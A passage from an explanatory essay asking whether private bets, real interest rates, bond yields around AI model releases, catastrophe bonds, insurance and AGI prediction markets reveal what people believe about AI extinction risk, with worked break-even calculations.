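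This would be the easiest of these disagreements to settle. Researchers could show several thousand people a short news article about AI risk. One group would read that an extinction contract was trading at 2 cents. A second group would read the same sentence with a note that nobody who bought YES could spend the winnings. A third group would see no price. Everyone would then estimate the risk and say whether they supported stricter rules for AI companies.

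If the first group gave much lower estimates than the third, the price would be falsely reassuring. If the note removed the difference, an exchange could solve most of the problem by printing the note beside the price, though newspapers could still quote the price without it.

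## Other ways money expresses a view on AI extinction

A few people have made private bets on AI extinction, and some economists think interest rates reflect lenders' and borrowers' views of the risk. Insurers and bond investors price smaller disasters, and traders price the arrival of advanced AI. These might substitute for an extinction contract, although each also measures something else.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

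In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world using an AI under their control.

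The order of payments avoids the problem that makes a YES share worthless. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 whatever happens later, and Caplan is owed money only if he can still use it.

Let *q* be the probability that AI ends the world by the deadline. If a dollar in 2030 is as good as a dollar in 2017, after adjusting for inflation, the bet breaks even when:

- (1 − *q*) × $200 = $100, so *q* = 50%

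But most people want something for waiting 13 years. Suppose someone who was certain to survive would want 2% a year above inflation to postpone spending. They would then need $129 in 2030 to give up $100 in 2017:

- (1 − *q*) × $200 = $100 × 1.02¹³ = $129, so *q* = 35%

At 4% a year the break-even probability falls to 17%, and at 5.5% it is zero.

Even these figures are too much to infer from the bet, because both men could have used a bank instead. If Caplan had put his $100 in a bond paying 2% above inflation, he would have $129 in 2030, compared with $200 from Yudkowsky, and neither sum would be any use after extinction. His opinion of AI therefore doesn't affect the comparison. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

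The same is true for Yudkowsky. If a bank would lend him $100 at 4% above inflation, he would owe it $167 in 2030 instead of owing Caplan $200, and he wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended first. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. He answered that it put two well-known people's predictions on record.

Yudkowsky warned against reading the bet even as a prediction, writing that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going.

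An exchange that requires full collateral could not offer this loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky would have to deposit the $200 repayment to receive $100, which would leave him with $100 less to spend until 2030. Without collateral, Caplan has to trust him to repay. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how strongly he believed in the danger, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a repayment.

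### Later bets

Few people have followed their example. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn did. Colbourn accepted $250 and will pay Caplan $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030.

Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Grilo, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million.

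| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Length | Equivalent interest rate above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | About 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% |

Ignoring interest, all three bets break even at a 50% chance of doom. But that chance works out to about 5% a year over 13 years and about 17% a year over 3.7 years. Colbourn's terms therefore seem to reflect a much more urgent fear.

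They may also be a sign that the borrower has few alternatives. A commenter on Grilo's post said that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him, and that loans backed by cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. At that rate he would have owed roughly €14,200. He accepted worse terms largely to show that he took the danger seriously, which he couldn't have done with a private loan.

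Grilo had to consider the chance of not being repaid. Grilo expected to get 90% of the money, more than the 60% needed to make the bet worthwhile if shares returned 5% a year above inflation.

*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of Caplan's bets. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided about whether the result will be very good or very bad. He wins $5,000 if a sufficiently dramatic change happens by the end of 2044. A bet that covers both outcomes can't show which one the bettor expects, and interest rates have the same drawback.

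### Why fear of extinction might raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that long-term interest rates show what investors believe about advanced AI. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It starts from a standard equation for saving:

- *r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the return on a loan after inflation), *g* is the economy's growth rate, and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. The term *ρ* measures how heavily people discount the future, both because they are impatient and because they might not live to see it.

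People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more and *r* rises with *g*. People who expect to be dead by then also have less reason to save, so *r* rises with *ρ*.

Chow and colleagues give an example with *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and explosive growth of 30% a year gives 31%. If investors came to believe that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, *ρ* would rise to about 6% and, with growth still at 2%, the interest rate would rise to about 8%. Growth of 7% a year with no extinction risk would also give 8%, so one can't tell from the interest rate alone whether investors expect faster growth or fear extinction.

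At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who thought investors were mistaken could profit by betting that rates would rise.

There is little direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. The closest evidence is about individuals. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, and they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

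Caplan says he has never met a person afraid of AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. Some people with this fear might prefer to spend their money on preventing extinction, as Colbourn did, and many might keep saving in case they are wrong.

The risk of a disaster that people would survive can instead lower interest rates, because people save more when they expect hard times. Rates might therefore be lower if bond investors feared a terrible but survivable AI accident than if they feared nothing.

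The growth half of the argument is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AI mainly creates new kinds of goods, for instance, people might save to buy them later. Rates could also rise for other reasons. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for wealth before advanced AI arrives, because the richest will control most of the automated labour. This competition could push one-year rates to 10–16% without anyone fearing extinction.

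### Bond yields around AI model releases

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI by tracking bond yields when AI companies release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if faster progress made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction.

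To check whether this was luck, the researchers repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. Forecasters had moved their estimates earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress.

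In a simple model, the fall means investors expected slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so abundant that money no longer matters. If a lower chance of an extreme outcome explained the whole fall, each release would have cut that annual chance by 0.098 percentage points, and the 30 releases together would have cut it by 2.93 points.

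Investors would have had to start out believing the chance was at least 2.93% a year, or about one in four over a decade. It is hard to believe bond traders thought it was that high before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider several of the model's assumptions implausible.

Comparing two types of government bond provides a further test of the extinction explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk should change both prices by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Around model releases, the ratio changed for bonds lasting nine years or more, so changes in extinction risk can't be the whole explanation.

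Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer a more optimistic explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more. This makes its debt safer, so investors accept lower yields. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. But the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

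AI might also enrich people who save most of their income, or make ordinary workers poorer and more eager to hold safe bonds. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep under their own control, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Any explanation may have to account for this difference.

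### Interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. The real yield on 10-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it was 2.91%, up 1.06 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If fear of extinction explained the entire 1.3-point rise since 2022, investors' estimate of the risk would have increased by about 1.3 percentage points a year, or about 12% over ten years.

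Other causes are much more likely. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for 2025. Lenders demand higher returns when so many borrowers want money at once, whether or not they expect AI to cause extinction. By early December, traders were also certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its short-term rate that month, according to *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (Dow Jones, 2026).

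The borrowing affects US Treasury yields. AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by five large technology companies. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the 10-year yield rose about 0.038 percentage points more on days when the companies announced bonds than on other days.

Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attribute about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity and 25% to corporate borrowing. The remaining 5% is about 1% of the total rise. Even if all of it reflected fear of extinction, that fear would have added only about a hundredth of a percentage point to yields over the past year.

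ING's split is an estimate, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI affects long-term yields even that much. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, those yields barely moved. Brooks takes this as evidence that government deficits are driving yields. One week is a short test, but fear of extinction explains that week no better than the other AI explanations do.

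Today's real rate is still well below the 5.5% that would have made Caplan's first bet a mistake. This weakly suggests that investors with large sums at stake don't expect imminent extinction, if they would act on such a belief. But the rate can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from one of 0.5%, because ordinary news about deficits or central banks moves yields by more than that difference.

### Bonds and insurance for disasters

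Some investments pay out explicitly when large numbers of people die. In 2003 Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, arranged the sale of $400 million of extreme-mortality bonds. Investors earned extra interest, but would start to lose their money if an index of death rates in five countries rose more than 30% above its 2002 level. If the index rose 50%, they would lose everything. The money they lost would help Swiss Re pay the extra life insurance claims.

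The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. Covid-19 met their payout conditions in 2020, and investors lost $132.5 million, which went towards helping poor countries respond.

Financial products can therefore lawfully pay out on mass death, even while Kalshi advertises that it offers no death markets. These bonds are securities for professional investors, not event contracts on an exchange. The organisation that receives the money has losses to cover or people to help, whereas a trader who buys YES shares on a disaster need not have either.

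A similar bond could cover AI. Suppose an insurer sells a bond whose investors lose their money if an official inquiry attributes 10,000 deaths to an AI system. If investors want an extra 4 percentage points of interest a year, they break even when the annual chance of losing everything is about 4%. But investors in catastrophe bonds usually want extra interest that exceeds their average loss. If they want twice their average loss, the same 4 points implies a risk of about 2%.

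The method fails for extinction because investors wouldn't mind forfeiting money that nobody could spend, and the insurer would have no reason to pay extra interest for money it would receive after everyone had died.

Ordinary insurance is even less informative about the largest risks. In 2025, some insurers began selling cover for losses from faulty AI tools, while several large American ones asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US insurers in January 2026. An exclusion suggests that insurers find a risk hard to price or fear thousands of claims at once, for example if many businesses depend on the same faulty model, but it doesn't give a probability. Insurers that do offer cover limit the payout, so a policy that pays at most $10 million doesn't need a higher price even if the worst accident might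 cause $10 trillion in losses.

### Prices for advanced AI

The exchanges' contracts on AGI might seem to offer a shortcut, since AI probably has to become very capable before it can kill everyone. Leaving aside extinction caused by less advanced systems, the calculation is:

- chance of extinction = chance of advanced AI × chance of extinction if advanced AI arrives

A milestone contract gives only the first number on the right. The table combines three forecasts with three estimates of the second number. The highest estimate is Colbourn's 90%, and the other two are illustrations.

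| Forecast of advanced AI | Chance it arrives | Extinction risk if the second number is 0.1% | If it is 10% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (Polymarket, June 2026) | 12% | 0.012% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029 (Kalshi) | 44% | 0.044% | 4.4% | 39.6% |
| Human-level AI before 2040 (Metaculus) | 95% | 0.095% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

The table's results depend on taking the announcement contracts at face value. They are not forecasts of extinction by the dates shown, because a dangerous system might do its damage years after it arrives.

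Disagreement about the second number affects the estimate of extinction risk far more than the choice of market does. At Kalshi's price of 44 cents, the estimate ranges from less than one in two thousand to nearly two in five. A more accurate price wouldn't narrow that range much. The Metaculus forecast has been above 95% since autumn 2023, according to Andrews and Farboodi, so it has almost no room to rise even if people become much more worried.

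A milestone price can even move in the opposite direction from the risk of extinction. Suppose a company discovers a way to make powerful AI easier to build and easier to control. The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 might rise from 44% to 60%, while the chance that such an AGI would cause extinction falls from 10% to 5%. The overall risk would fall from 4.4% to 3%, but anyone watching the exchange would see only that AGI had become more likely.

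The payment problem also slightly affects the prices of milestone contracts. Suppose traders expect a 44% chance of AGI and a 10% chance that AGI, if it arrives, kills everyone before the exchange pays out. The YES side can then use its winnings in 39.6% of cases, and the NO side in 56%. Traders care only about the 95.6% of cases in which they survive, so the fair price of YES is 39.6 divided by 95.6, or about 41 cents. The price understates the chance of AGI by more when traders think AGI is more dangerous.

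One small private bet came closer to providing the missing number. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a superintelligent AI that didn't share human aims and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if that outcome has a 1% chance. That could mean a 50% chance of such an AI and a 98% chance that it would then destroy the world, or chances of 10% and 90%.
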